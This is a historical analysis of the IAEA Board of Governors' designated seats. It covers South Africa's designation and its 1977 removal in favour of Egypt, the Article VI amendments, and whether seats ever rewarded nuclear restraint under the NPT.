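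The apartheid government therefore held the designated seat for a region where more and more states were emerging from colonial rule. The historian Gabrielle Hecht uses South Africa's role in the early IAEA to argue that the agency's supposed separation of technology from politics never existed in practice. The designation supports her argument because the Board could present it as a technical judgment, but it depended on political choices about how to draw the areas and whether to count uranium.

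### The broken understanding of 1957

States in Africa and the Middle East had asked for more representation from the start. At the New York conference, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed guaranteeing the area two elected seats. Mexico warned that Latin America would then ask for a similar guarantee. The amendment failed on a tied vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. Liberia's proposal to split Africa and the Middle East into two areas lost by 31 votes to 15.

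Three of the ten elected seats belonged to no particular area. South Africa told the Board in February 1961 that the twelve negotiating states had an informal understanding that two of these "floating" seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. The understanding was unwritten, and not all governments accepted that they were bound by it. In the 1957 election, Guatemala and Peru took two of the floating seats, but the third went to Turkey instead of Morocco, the second candidate from Africa and the Middle East.

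Wadsworth's report gives some support to South Africa's account. He forecast four seats for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East, counting both designated and elected members. Those are the totals the formula produces if the floating seats are divided as South Africa described. Wadsworth was writing in April 1956, before any dispute, so he had no reason to invent the arrangement. But his forecast does not prove that anyone promised to vote accordingly.

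In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the area's representation. The Board considered several ideas the following year:

- South Africa proposed raising the number of elected seats from ten to twelve and allocating two of them to Africa and the Middle East.
- Argentina proposed two more designated seats instead, one for Africa and the Middle East and one for Latin America. It feared that Latin America would lose floating seats under the South African plan.
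- The Soviet Union called for dividing the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states, though it made no formal proposal.

South Africa already had a designated seat, so it could support more elected seats without losing anything. Argentina had more at stake, because a second designated seat for Latin America would probably have let Argentina and Brazil hold one each instead of taking turns. The Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". Wadsworth had privately told Dulles much the same thing in 1956.

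Iraq and Mexico revised the South African plan to guarantee three of the twelve elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Argentina withdrew its own proposal for lack of support and was the only Board member to oppose the revised plan. Canada backed it "without enthusiasm". The General Conference adopted the amendment in 1961, but it could not take effect until two thirds of the agency's members had accepted it.

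At the same session, the General Conference did not elect an African candidate to the Board. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The United Kingdom then proposed inviting two African states to take part in the Board's work with every right of a member except the vote. Some governors called the proposal "second-class membership", although none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia expressed interest, and they joined as observers after the 1962 General Conference again failed to elect an African state.

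The amendment took effect on 31 January 1963, according to the IAEA's *Statute*. That September, Congo, Iran and Morocco held the area's three elected seats, and neither of the two former observers was on the Board. The enlargement removed no designated seats, not even South Africa's. Designated members still held 13 of the 25 seats, enough to win an ordinary vote without any elected member's support.

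## Did designated seats ever reward nuclear restraint?

No rule has ever made restraint a qualification for a designated seat. If the Board ever rewarded it in practice, the most likely occasion was an amendment to Article VI that the General Conference adopted in September 1970, six months after the NPT entered into force. The amendment raised the number of globally advanced members from five to nine. West Germany and Italy gained designated seats when it took effect in 1973, and both joined the NPT in May 1975. The two governments' statements at the time give little support to reading this as a bargain in which they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for a lasting place on the Board. Several states that refused the treaty altogether also held the same kind of seat.

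### The rival plans

The NPT gave the agency far more to inspect, which led governments to reconsider who should run it. In 1968 a UN conference of non-nuclear-weapon states recommended a broader Board with more developing countries. The General Conference then asked the Board to review Article VI, with the aims of reflecting progress in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, representing regions fairly, and keeping the Board effective. The General Conference did not mention NPT membership in its request.

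A committee open to all members began work in April 1969, and Mayhew counts eight competing proposals by February 1970. The proposals differed on what should earn a state a privileged seat.

| Plan | Privileged seats | What would earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and co-sponsors (adopted after revisions) | The nine most advanced states, plus the most advanced in each area without one of the nine | Nuclear technology |
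| Soviet Union and allies | The five most advanced states, plus the most advanced in each area without one of the five | Nuclear technology |
| Mexico | The five most advanced states, plus three from each of five regions | Nuclear technology and geography |
| Belgium | Three categories of seats, based on power capacity, fuel-cycle activity and other nuclear interests | The size and range of a civil nuclear programme |
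| Pakistan (1969 version) | Permanent seats for nuclear-weapon states only | Nuclear weapons |
| United Arab Republic (Egypt) | Four seats for the nuclear-weapon states other than China | Nuclear weapons |

None of these plans rewarded a state for nuclear restraint. Pakistan's plan would have penalized it, since a state that renounced the bomb could never have qualified for a permanent seat. Pakistan's delegation argued that "if permanent seats have to be retained", only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The "if" suggests that Pakistan would have been happy with no permanent seats. Its plan would also have taken away the seat that India, its rival, had held since 1957. The proposal found little support, and by 1970 Pakistan had replaced it with a compromise that kept seats for the five most advanced states.

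The Italian plan mainly benefited Italy and West Germany. Raising the number of top places to nine opened four new ones. Two probably went to India and Japan, which already held designated seats as the most advanced states in their areas, so promoting them added no seats. The other two went to West Germany and Italy. Apart from Brazil, which took its turn in place of Argentina, they were the only states designated as "most advanced" in 1973 that had not been in that category in 1963.

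The Soviet Union objected that the plan would upset the "political balance" of the original Article VI and might discourage states from joining the NPT. It is hard to see which states it meant. The Soviet Union and the allies that spoke against the plan had already ratified the treaty. Among the advanced states that had signed but not ratified it, West Germany and Italy stood to gain seats and Japan stood to keep its seat. Indonesia's delegate did report a suggestion that some countries would "withhold ratification" if a certain amendment passed, according to the IAEA's *One Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1971). He did not make clear whether he meant ratification of the NPT or of the amendment.

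Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland proposed a last compromise. It would have set the number of globally advanced states at seven and allowed no area more than two designated members. Western Europe would have received two extra elected seats instead. Poland's delegate said that the two states "so eager to become permanent Members" could be elected and re-elected, "which in fact amounted to the same thing". The IAEA's *One Hundred and Forty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1971) records that the General Conference rejected the compromise by 41 votes to 11, with 25 abstentions. It then adopted the Italian plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

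Many of those 54 states had their own reasons. The amendment also raised the number of elected seats from 12 to 22, and most of the new seats went to developing countries. Nigeria's delegate said his government's vote for it was not meant to give European countries permanent seats or to contest their right to them. Mexico abstained because it doubted that enough states would ratify the amendment, though its delegate praised the text for giving "quasi-permanent seats to countries very advanced in nuclear technology". None of the delegates who explained their votes that afternoon described the seats as a reward for nuclear restraint.

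### What West Germany and Italy asked for

West Germany had many concerns about the NPT. In January 1969, its foreign ministry told the embassy in Washington that the government had no reservations about non-proliferation as a principle, and that the most important issue was the Soviet Union's discriminatory attitude towards West Germany (Duckwitz, *Duckwitz an Botschaft Washington*, 1969). Part of the problem was the UN Charter's clauses on former enemy states, which Moscow had read as permitting intervention. When West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, the US Secretary of State said that the Charter gave no country a right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany, and reaffirmed American security guarantees (Wilson Center, *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn*, 1969).

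West Germany also made declarations when it signed the treaty, which are reprinted in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) by IALANA, a lawyers' campaign group. Among other things, it declared that the treaty was not to hamper European unification, that disarmament talks were to begin without delay, and that signing did not mean recognising East Germany. Ratification depended on safeguards talks between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, according to the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 15293* (1969). Euratom already had its own inspectors, and its members wanted to settle how the two systems would fit together before they ratified.

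At the 1970 General Conference, the West German delegate treated ratification and the Board as separate subjects. According to the IAEA's *One Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1971), he said his government wished to ratify soon and trusted that the outcome of the Euratom talks would allow it. Near the end of the speech, he endorsed the Italian plan, saying it best met the General Conference's three criteria.

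The Euratom states signed their safeguards agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, and the amendment of Article VI took effect on 1 June, according to the IAEA's *The Amendment of Article VI. A-D of the Statute* (1973). The West German government sent parliament its bill to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty that September, and either event could have prompted it. The summary at the head of the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), cites the government's wish for every state to commit to the treaty's principles and other states' political expectations of West Germany. It also mentions that West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954. If restraint had been enough to earn a designated seat, West Germany could have had one on the first Board in 1957.

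Italy came closer to linking the treaty with the Board. Its delegate told the 1970 conference that countries whose responsibilities would be "much increased by their adherence to NPT had the right to expect" a revision of Article VI to give them a larger say. But he did not threaten that Italy would stay out of the treaty if it was denied a seat. Italy had signed the NPT in January 1969, before the committee on Article VI met, and he said it would take part in the safeguards agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.

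The Soviet delegate told the conference that the countries "so insistently claiming permanent seats on the Board" should ratify the NPT as soon as possible. He called this one of two essential conditions for settling Article VI quickly. The other was to admit states that the agency had kept out, by which he chiefly meant East Germany, an early party to the NPT. The Soviet demand for ratification was self-interested, but it would have come close to making ratification a qualification for a seat. The conference adopted the amendment without that condition.

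A private understanding is still possible, since governments rarely announce such bargains in plenary speeches. But West Germany and Italy could have gained their seats without one, because both had a good case under the test already in the Statute. West Germany employed about 25,000 people in nuclear research and engineering in 1970. It had 900 megawatts of nuclear power capacity installed and another 5,000 under construction or on order, some of it for export. Italy claimed third place in the world for nuclear electricity.

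In 1973 West Germany and Italy held designated seats without having ratified the NPT, while Sweden, which had ratified in January 1970, held an elected seat that would expire after two years. Sweden had studied how to build a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s and then dropped the idea. Its delegate regretted that so few of the other "threshold" countries, meaning those capable of making nuclear weapons, had ratified. By then Sweden had five large power reactors on order or under construction. The amendment had abolished the technical-assistance seat that Sweden held on the first Board. Sweden's first large reactor was still undergoing tests in 1970, so the Board could fairly have judged Italy more advanced, and Sweden's earlier ratification did not make up the difference.

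### The designated states of September 1973

Most of the states that held designated seats were not among the first to accept the NPT, which suggests that the seats did not reward restraint in general. This table shows when each of the 12 designated states joined.

| State | Joined the NPT | Position in September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 1968 | Party, with nuclear weapons |
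| Canada | January 1969 | Party |
| Soviet Union | March 1970 | Party, with nuclear weapons |
| United States | March 1970 | Party, with nuclear weapons |
| Australia | January 1973 | Party |
| West Germany | May 1975 | Signed but not ratified |
| Italy | May 1975 | Signed but not ratified |
| Japan | June 1976 | Signed but not ratified |
| South Africa | July 1991 | Not signed |
| France | August 1992 | Not signed, with nuclear weapons |
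| Brazil | September 1998 | Not signed |
| India | Never | Not signed |

Five of the 12 were parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A United Nations report on the treaty's 1975 review conference offers a partial check. The conference's preparatory committee consisted of NPT parties that sat on the IAEA Board or on the main disarmament committee in Geneva. It included the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States but not South Africa, even though South Africa was on the Board.

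Only two of the five states, Canada and Australia, had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Australia had made that promise just eight months earlier. The other three were nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT allowed to keep their arsenals.

Twelve of the 22 elected members were parties: Bulgaria, Costa Rica, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Ghana, Hungary, Ireland, Lebanon, Mexico, Peru, the Philippines and Sweden. None of the elected members had nuclear weapons at the time, so the fair comparison is with the eight designated states that also had none, of which only two were parties. Advanced states had more facilities to open to inspectors and more to lose by giving up the option of a bomb, so they could be expected to hesitate longer. The difference therefore does not mean that a designated seat discouraged states from joining.

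Treaty membership is also an imperfect measure of restraint. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not build nuclear weapons while they delayed ratification, and Euratom inspectors were already checking civil material in West Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union and the United States, both parties to the treaty, kept enlarging their arsenals. If restraint were judged by conduct, some states that had not ratified would count as restrained, and some that had ratified would not. By either measure, the Board gave the same kind of seat to restrained and unrestrained states.

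In 2025–26, India was the only designated state outside the NPT. The number of such states has fallen since 1973 because nearly every country has now joined the treaty, and the way the Board picks its members had little to do with it.

### India, Argentina, Brazil and China

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Board nevertheless kept India in its designated seat. It could have dropped India, as it did South Africa three years later.

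India called the explosion peaceful, which sounded less odd in the agency then than it would now. The Soviet delegate had told the 1970 General Conference about nuclear explosions that increased the output of an oil field, stopped a gas blow-out and created two reservoirs. The NPT forbids its non-nuclear-weapon parties to make any nuclear explosive device, whatever the purpose, but India had not joined, so it broke no promise under the treaty. Article VI of the Statute gave the Board no reason to consider India less advanced after the explosion, which if anything proved its skill. The consequences for India were in trade. Canada ended its nuclear co-operation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

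Argentina and Brazil shared Latin America's designated seat for decades while they stayed out of the NPT. Both developed uranium enrichment without full international safeguards. Argentina announced its success in 1983, and Brazil did so in 1987. The weighted criteria of 1989 would have given an enrichment plant closed to inspectors as many points as one open to them.

Argentina and Brazil changed course around 1990. In 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency and agreed to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. This is among the clearest cases of two capable rivals verifiably restraining their nuclear programs, but it did not improve their standing on the Board, where they shared one designated seat before the change and still share one.

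When China joined the agency in 1984, the General Conference voted to add a tenth place for it among the globally advanced states, a change Mayhew calls "a quiet amendment". China had tested its first nuclear weapon twenty years earlier and did not join the NPT until March 1992. The agency had much less trouble making room for a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty than it had with West Germany and Italy.

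In all of these cases the Board applied the test in Article VI of the Statute more or less as written. That test measures a state's technical ability, regardless of how the state uses it.

### Did a seat draw states towards safeguards?

Defenders of this practice can argue that the agency needed capable states inside, where they would help write the safeguards rules, come to trust the inspectors and face pressure from other governments. On this view, the seats were never meant as rewards. In 1973, a rule limiting designated seats to NPT parties would have removed seven of the 12 states that held them, including France, India, Japan and West Germany. The agency would have lost much of its expertise and pushed away the countries whose co-operation mattered most.

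The harm done by excluding states is a serious objection to any strict membership rule, but it is harder to show that the seats themselves changed any state's nuclear policy. All but one of the seven states eventually joined the NPT, but so did almost every other state. South Africa, which lost its designated seat in 1977, joined in 1991, before France and Brazil. The end of apartheid explains its decision better than anything the Board did, so its case doesn't show that exclusion works either. India has been on the Board from the beginning and has never joined the NPT. It agreed in 2008 to put more of its civil reactors under safeguards, but as part of a deal that gave it access to nuclear trade.

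China fits the argument best. Soon after it joined the agency, it offered to open some civil facilities to inspectors, and it entered the NPT eight years later. Inclusion may well have helped. But China could have had most of the same contact with inspectors and other governments as an ordinary member. It also wanted foreign reactors, whose suppliers cared about safeguards. The designated seat was only one of several things that changed for China in those years.

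The committee that drafted the model NPT safeguards agreement in 1970 was open to all IAEA members, so West Germany could influence the safeguards without a designated seat. West Germany's delegate praised the committee's work that September, three years before his country was designated.

The NPT made a Board seat more valuable to states that joined the treaty. Under Article VIII, reprinted in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that is on the IAEA Board when the amendment is circulated. A party with a permanent place on the Board therefore has a permanent veto over amendments, which a state outside the treaty does not get from its seat. This gives a designated state an incentive to join, although the parties have never amended the NPT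 and the veto has remained theoretical.

Board members that joined the treaty could also help prepare its review conferences. West Germany and Italy were on the Board throughout the preparations for the first conference, but they could not join the preparatory committee because they had not ratified the treaty. The committee finished its work in February 1975. The two countries joined the treaty on 2 May, three days before the conference opened and nearly two years after the Board had given them their seats.

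## How did South Africa lose its seat in 1977, and what did the loss achieve?

In June 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, by 19 votes to 13 with one abstention. South Africa's nuclear industry was far more advanced than Egypt's, but the majority objected to it mainly because of apartheid. Over the next fourteen years South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT. The Board did not return the seat until 1995, the year after the country's first democratic elections.

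### How the seat became vulnerable

South Africa kept its seat when the amended Article VI took effect in 1973, but it had opposed the amendment with good reason. Fischer explains in *History of the IAEA*, which the agency published, that the amendment separated the Middle East from Africa's area. While the two shared an area, Israel was the only credible alternative to South Africa on technical grounds, and Arab members would never have accepted Israel. After the separation, the Board could present Egypt as the alternative.

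The amendment also changed who made the decision by giving developing countries a slim majority on the new Board of 34. Designated members had held a majority on the old Board.

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, first used its numbers against South Africa at the General Conference in Rio de Janeiro in September 1976, when it asked the Board to review its customary designation of South Africa. The Conference also elected Egypt to a floating seat until 1978, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976).

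### Who voted for Egypt

The Chairman of the Board nominated Egypt the following June, and the Board voted to uphold his choice. Fischer gives only the vote totals, but the same countries voted on South Africa again in December 1979, when the General Conference decided whether to accept its delegation. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980) lists each country's vote. This table sorts the 34 Board members of June 1977 by their 1979 votes.

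| Members of the Board in June 1977 | Number | Vote in December 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States, West Germany | 13 | For accepting South Africa's delegation |
| Bangladesh, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Libya, Malaysia, Mexico, Niger, Nigeria, Pakistan, Philippines, Poland, Senegal, Soviet Union, Yugoslavia | 16 | For rejecting it |
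| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia | 4 | Abstained |
| Panama | 1 | Did not vote |

The first row has 13 members, the same number that opposed Egypt's nomination. If they were the same 13, the 16 states in the second row probably all supported Egypt, while three of the five Latin American states in the last two rows joined them, one abstained and one did not vote. This is an inference, but if the Board had split along some other line, the matching number would be a strange coincidence.

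Nine of the twelve designated states are in the first row. On this reading, most of the states the Board counted as advanced wanted to keep South Africa, and the elected members outvoted them. The vote was fairly close, and would have been tied if three governors had switched sides.

### What happened to the technical test

According to Fischer, the Chairman nominated Egypt under the Statute's own test, describing it as the African member most advanced in nuclear technology "including the production of source materials". Egypt produced no source materials, and Fischer calls its nuclear programme "very modest". South Africa was a major uranium producer and had a research reactor, a pilot enrichment plant and two power reactors on the way.

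Niger, which already had an elected seat on the Board, mined uranium and so fitted that part of the test better than Egypt did. Even without South Africa, the Board would not have chosen Egypt on the basis of uranium alone.

Fischer calls the 1977 decision "patently political" and contrasts it with the Board's handling of an earlier dispute. The Board appointed no experts in 1977, but it had appointed three to weigh the evidence in 1962, when Argentina challenged Brazil's designation for the third time. Both governments had to support their claims with facts. The experts found no sufficient basis for calling either country the most advanced, and by then the two had agreed to take turns.

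The contrast is less damning because Argentina and Brazil were close enough in nuclear technology for experts to be useful. South Africa was so clearly ahead of Egypt that no panel was needed to establish it, and the majority had no reason to commission a report confirming it.

The Board kept the language of the technical test and so avoided writing a new rule that a government's conduct could disqualify it from a designated seat. Nor did it define which conduct would. South Africa therefore had no official list of conditions for regaining its seat, and later Boards had no standard to apply to other states.

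### Egypt's other seat

Egypt's elected term had another year to run, so it would have been on the Board in 1977–78 without the designation. The decision's immediate effect was to remove South Africa and free a seat for another country.

The General Conference had to fill that seat in September 1977, as the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977) explained, so it elected twelve members instead of the usual eleven. Senegal won the vacant seat with 75 of the 76 valid votes. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978), Senegal promised to serve only the remaining year of Egypt's term, so that the rotation among areas would stay on schedule.

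Senegal was already on the Board, in one of Africa's own elected seats, and its term was about to expire. It could move to the floating seat without a break because that seat belonged to a different category. Africa had six members on the Board before and after these changes, but South Africa was no longer one of them.

When Belgium gave up its designated seat in 2025, the General Conference elected it to another seat on the Board. South Africa could not have switched seats this way in 1977, because it would have needed votes from the governments that had just campaigned for its removal. Losing its designated seat therefore meant leaving the Board.

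### Apartheid, representation and the bomb

African governments had several objections to South Africa's seat, most prominently apartheid, and did not always distinguish between them. Fischer writes that worldwide revulsion against apartheid made the loss of the seat "politically inevitable" sooner or later. The Western states that defended South Africa's place in the agency also condemned apartheid, but argued that the agency was a technical body and that such disputes belonged in the UN General Assembly.

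A second objection was that South Africa could not represent a continent whose governments rejected it. Sudan's delegate said in 1979 that the Board had removed South Africa because the country had "taken sides against all of Africa" and was not fit to represent the continent permanently. In September 1977, Zaire's delegate had welcomed the change while arguing more broadly that Africa and the Middle East should have representation that matched their numbers.

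The Statute's wording gives this argument limited support. Article VI calls the elected members "representatives" of their areas, while the designated member for an area is just the most advanced state there. African governments also counted South Africa as African when it suited them. When Egypt, Nigeria and three other states asked for more elected seats in 1977, the table attached to their plan included South Africa among Africa's 25 members (IAEA, *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute*, 1977).

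But South Africa qualified for its seat only as the Board's pick for its area, not on technical merit alone. A guaranteed seat may be worth little to an area if nearly every government there rejects the member the Board picks.

Suspicion that South Africa was building a bomb mattered less at this stage. Some governments already had suspicions, because South Africa had refused to join the NPT and had an enrichment plant that inspectors had never seen. But the Board voted in June, and the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert until August, so the discovery cannot explain the vote. The United States confirmed the find, and several Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon any test.

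South Africa used its speech at the General Conference that September to deny Soviet accusations that it was developing nuclear weapons, the UK Embassy in Vienna (1977) reported to London. The day before that report, a conference committee had discussed whether to accept South Africa's credentials, the documents that authorise a delegation to represent its government. The IAEA's *Record of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1978) shows that Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Sudan and India all wanted to reject them. The five talked about apartheid and whether the government represented its people. None of them mentioned the Kalahari site, although it had been in the news for a month.

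West Germany's delegate cited nuclear policy as a reason to keep South Africa in. He warned that rejecting credentials on political grounds would cause the agency's members "to lose all control" over nuclear activities in the countries concerned. The Soviet Union wanted to reject the credentials of Chile and South Korea as well. The committee condemned apartheid by consensus but did not reject South Africa's credentials, according to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1977).

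The Board's treatment of India supports the same conclusion. When Pakistan raised India's nuclear explosion at the Board's meetings in June 1974, every governor who spoke, apart from India's, expressed concern, but according to Fischer, nobody suggested that the Board should condemn the explosion. Three years later the Board removed South Africa, which had not tested a nuclear device.

In 1977 the designated seat passed from South Africa to Egypt, and both were outside the NPT. Egypt had signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until February 1981, so it was not an obvious choice for a Board that wanted to reward restraint, either.

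### New Delhi, 1979

South Africa's opponents tried again when the General Conference met in New Delhi in December 1979. Shortly beforehand, the US State Department told its diplomats in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Austria* that excluding South Africa "would work against non-proliferation interests", and instructed the American delegation to lead the defence of South Africa's credentials. The department also worried that Australia would give up its place on the conference's General Committee to Malaysia, which would tip the committee against South Africa.

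Seven committee members, including Malaysia, supported Nigeria's proposal to reject South Africa's credentials. Six opposed it, and Ecuador abstained on behalf of the Latin American states. Australia later voted with South Africa in the full conference, so having Australia on the committee instead of Malaysia would have reversed the result.

Before the full conference voted, Director General Sigvard Eklund asked to speak, "with reluctance", about the consequences for safeguards. Inspectors had been checking South Africa's only operating reactor since 1965. Under an agreement the Board had approved in September 1976, they would also check two power plants then due to open in 1981 and 1982. South Africa had promised to report its exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states, and it had begun preliminary talks about safeguards at a planned commercial enrichment plant. Eklund thought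 South Africa might even join the NPT, and he had visited twice to encourage it to join.

Eklund acknowledged that the talks had not covered the pilot enrichment plant. This was a major omission, because the plant supplied the highly enriched uranium for South Africa's bombs.

Pakistan's delegate rejected the argument that the agency should treat South Africa leniently to keep it bound by its obligations, calling this "acquiescence in blackmail". Egypt's delegate added that South Africa wanted nuclear weapons, which put it in conflict with the principles of the Statute. By then the Kalahari site was not the only grounds for suspicion. That September an American satellite had detected a flash over the South Atlantic that might have been a nuclear test, although a US government panel concluded that it probably was not.

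Egypt overstated how clearly a weapons programme broke the Statute. Van Wyk (2014), in *Atoms, apartheid, and the agency*, agrees that South Africa's programme was contrary to it. But several nuclear-armed states held designated seats, so any rule that seeking a bomb was incompatible with membership did not apply to everyone.

South Africa's delegate, J. W. de Villiers, replied that the same authorities had issued his credentials as in every previous year. He added that other governments kept urging South Africa to co-operate on safeguards while taking away its opportunities to do so. The conference rejected his credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions.

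Finland objected that rejecting South Africa's credentials amounted to suspending it. Suspension required a two-thirds majority, while rejecting credentials required only a simple one. The 49 votes for rejection were just over two thirds of the 73 cast, but suspension also required a Board recommendation and a finding of persistent violations, and South Africa's opponents had neither.

De Villiers warned that the agency would regret the precedent, and it soon had reason to. In 1982, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, Arab states wanted the General Conference to suspend Israel but lacked the two-thirds majority they needed. According to Fischer, they challenged Israel's credentials instead and won by two votes, after a dispute over whether to count Madagascar's vote. The British and American delegations walked out. The method had worked against an isolated state, but it had much worse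 consequences when used against a state with powerful allies.

### The bomb, the NPT and the return to the Board

In 1974, three years before South Africa lost its seat, Prime Minister John Vorster approved the construction of a nuclear explosive, officially for civil engineering. South Africa held one of the Board's designated seats at the time. By the end of the 1980s it had built six bombs.

Van Wyk's *Nuclear diplomacy as niche diplomacy* dates the end of the programme to 1989, when the government began to shut it down. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the bombs had existed, and that year the IAEA verified that South Africa had dismantled them.

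The Board continued to designate Egypt throughout this period. According to Fischer, South Africa returned in 1995 with Egypt's agreement. Abdul Samad Minty, who had campaigned from exile against nuclear co-operation with the apartheid government, later recalled that the new government chose him in 1995 to serve on the Board. Because the two accounts agree, the date is fairly secure.

South Africa chaired the Board from October 2016 to September 2017. SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016) quotes the foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, calling the election an affirmation of the country's leadership on disarmament and non-proliferation, among other things. But the chair passes among the area groups by custom, and South Africa had also held it in 1959, under apartheid. The 2016 chairmanship shows that other governments fully accepted South Africa again, but it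 is weaker evidence that they were rewarding it for giving up its bombs.

### Did losing the seat make South Africa give up its weapons?

The Board never offered South Africa the seat in exchange for disarmament. Niger's delegate said in New Delhi that his country might review its position "if conditions changed" in South Africa, and in context he meant apartheid. The case that losing the seat helped bring about disarmament rests on the eventual outcome. South Africa resented the Board's punishment enough to complain about its "expulsion" two years later, and it eventually disarmed.

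The order of events in the 1990s is the best available test of whether the Board was waiting for South Africa to show nuclear restraint. The Board could have restored the seat in 1991, when South Africa joined the NPT, or in 1993, when inspectors confirmed that the bombs were gone. By then South Africa was the only country that had built its own nuclear weapons and given all of them up, but the Board left it without a seat until its government changed.

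The threat of losing membership altogether may have had more effect. In September 1987, when the General Conference was about to consider suspending South Africa, President P. W. Botha announced that his government was willing to discuss joining the NPT, and the conference put off its decision. The timing suggests that South Africa valued its remaining rights in the agency and would offer something to keep them. But it offered only to talk. It kept its bombs and stayed out of the treaty for almost four more years, so the announcement could have been a way to delay suspension while conceding little.

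### Did the loss make South Africa less co-operative?

Western governments feared the opposite effect, because a state that has lost its seat has less to lose by defying the agency, and other governments have fewer chances to talk to it. De Klerk's 1993 explanation of the programme gives this view some support. He said that South Africa had wanted a deterrent because it faced a Soviet-backed threat in the region, with Cuban troops in Angola, and was too isolated to count on outside help. Losing the Board seat was a small part of that isolation.

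But South Africa had not been very co-operative while it had the seat. In that time it built the pilot enrichment plant without safeguards and approved a nuclear explosive. The safeguards it did accept covered plants that relied on foreign suppliers, who insisted on inspections. The suppliers had leverage that the Board lacked, because South Africa needed their reactors and fuel.

Safeguards also continued after South Africa lost its seat. In December 1979, two and a half years after the Board's decision, Eklund could still list inspections, agreements and talks, and he was hopeful about the NPT. South Africa stayed in the agency even after New Delhi, and inspectors kept working at the plants covered by earlier agreements. If losing the seat reduced co-operation, the effect is hard to find in what inspectors were allowed to see. South Africa's record before 1977 gives little reason to think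 it would have opened the pilot plant to inspectors earlier if it had stayed on the Board, though that is possible.

### Security and the end of apartheid

The seat more likely made little difference either way, because South Africa had reasons to end its weapons programme that did not depend on who sat on the Board. *South Africa's SAFARI* (Van Wyk, 2013) notes that the programme ended as the Cold War's proxy wars in the region were ending and the country was moving towards democracy. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw from Angola. De Klerk became president in 1989 and wanted to end South Africa's isolation, which would have been difficult with a secret arsenal. Some observers also suspect that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress.

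Several pressures changed at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed, and a single case could not settle the question anyway. Still, security and politics explain the timing much better than the seat does. The programme began while South Africa was on the Board, continued after it left, and ended before it had any prospect of returning.

The 1977 decision achieved what most of its supporters seem to have wanted. It took a privileged position from the apartheid government and gave it to a state that other African governments accepted. It probably did little harm to safeguards, because the agency already had no access to the most dangerous plant.

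South Africa also gained standing from disarmament in the long run, although the Board's technical test for designated seats did not take disarmament into account. Van Wyk argues that successive governments after apartheid used their commitment to non-proliferation to create a "niche role" in nuclear diplomacy. They could speak about disarmament with an authority that few other governments had.

### Has the Board dropped any designated state since?

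South Africa appears to be the only designated state that the Board has removed because of its government's conduct. Other states have given up their seats under arrangements with their neighbours. In 1983 Belgium replaced Italy, which had led the campaign for more designated seats in 1970. South Africa replaced Egypt in 1995.

Fischer attributes Italy's departure to a gentlemen's agreement among Western European states outside the top category, under which Belgium, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland would take turns. Italy later closed all its nuclear power plants, and each of the other four stopped building reactors, froze further construction or decided to phase out the ones it had. Fischer remarks that they showed "few signs of embarrassment" about being designated as leading nuclear states. A state could apparently turn away from nuclear power and stay in the rotation.

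Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 again raised the question of removing a state from the Board. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, and Ukrainian officials have called for Russia to lose rights and privileges in the agency. When the Board designated Russia again in June 2026, the European Union protested but accepted that technology was the criterion for designation.

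The Board had enough critics of Russia to outvote it. In September 2022, it voted 26 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Russia to end its actions at Zaporizhzhia. That majority was larger than the one that removed South Africa. But designation depends on how advanced a state is in nuclear technology. Russia plainly meets that criterion, and a government can condemn an invasion without being willing to declare that Russia no longer does. Russia has lost elections in other international bodies since 2022, where governments could vote against it without giving a reason.

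The formula also protects Russia better than it protected South Africa. To remove South Africa, the Board had to overlook only one comparison, with Egypt. It would have to misapply the test twice to remove Russia. Russia is among the ten most advanced states in the world on any plausible measure, and if the Board left it out of the ten, Eastern Europe would be entitled to a regional pick, for which Russia would be the strongest candidate.

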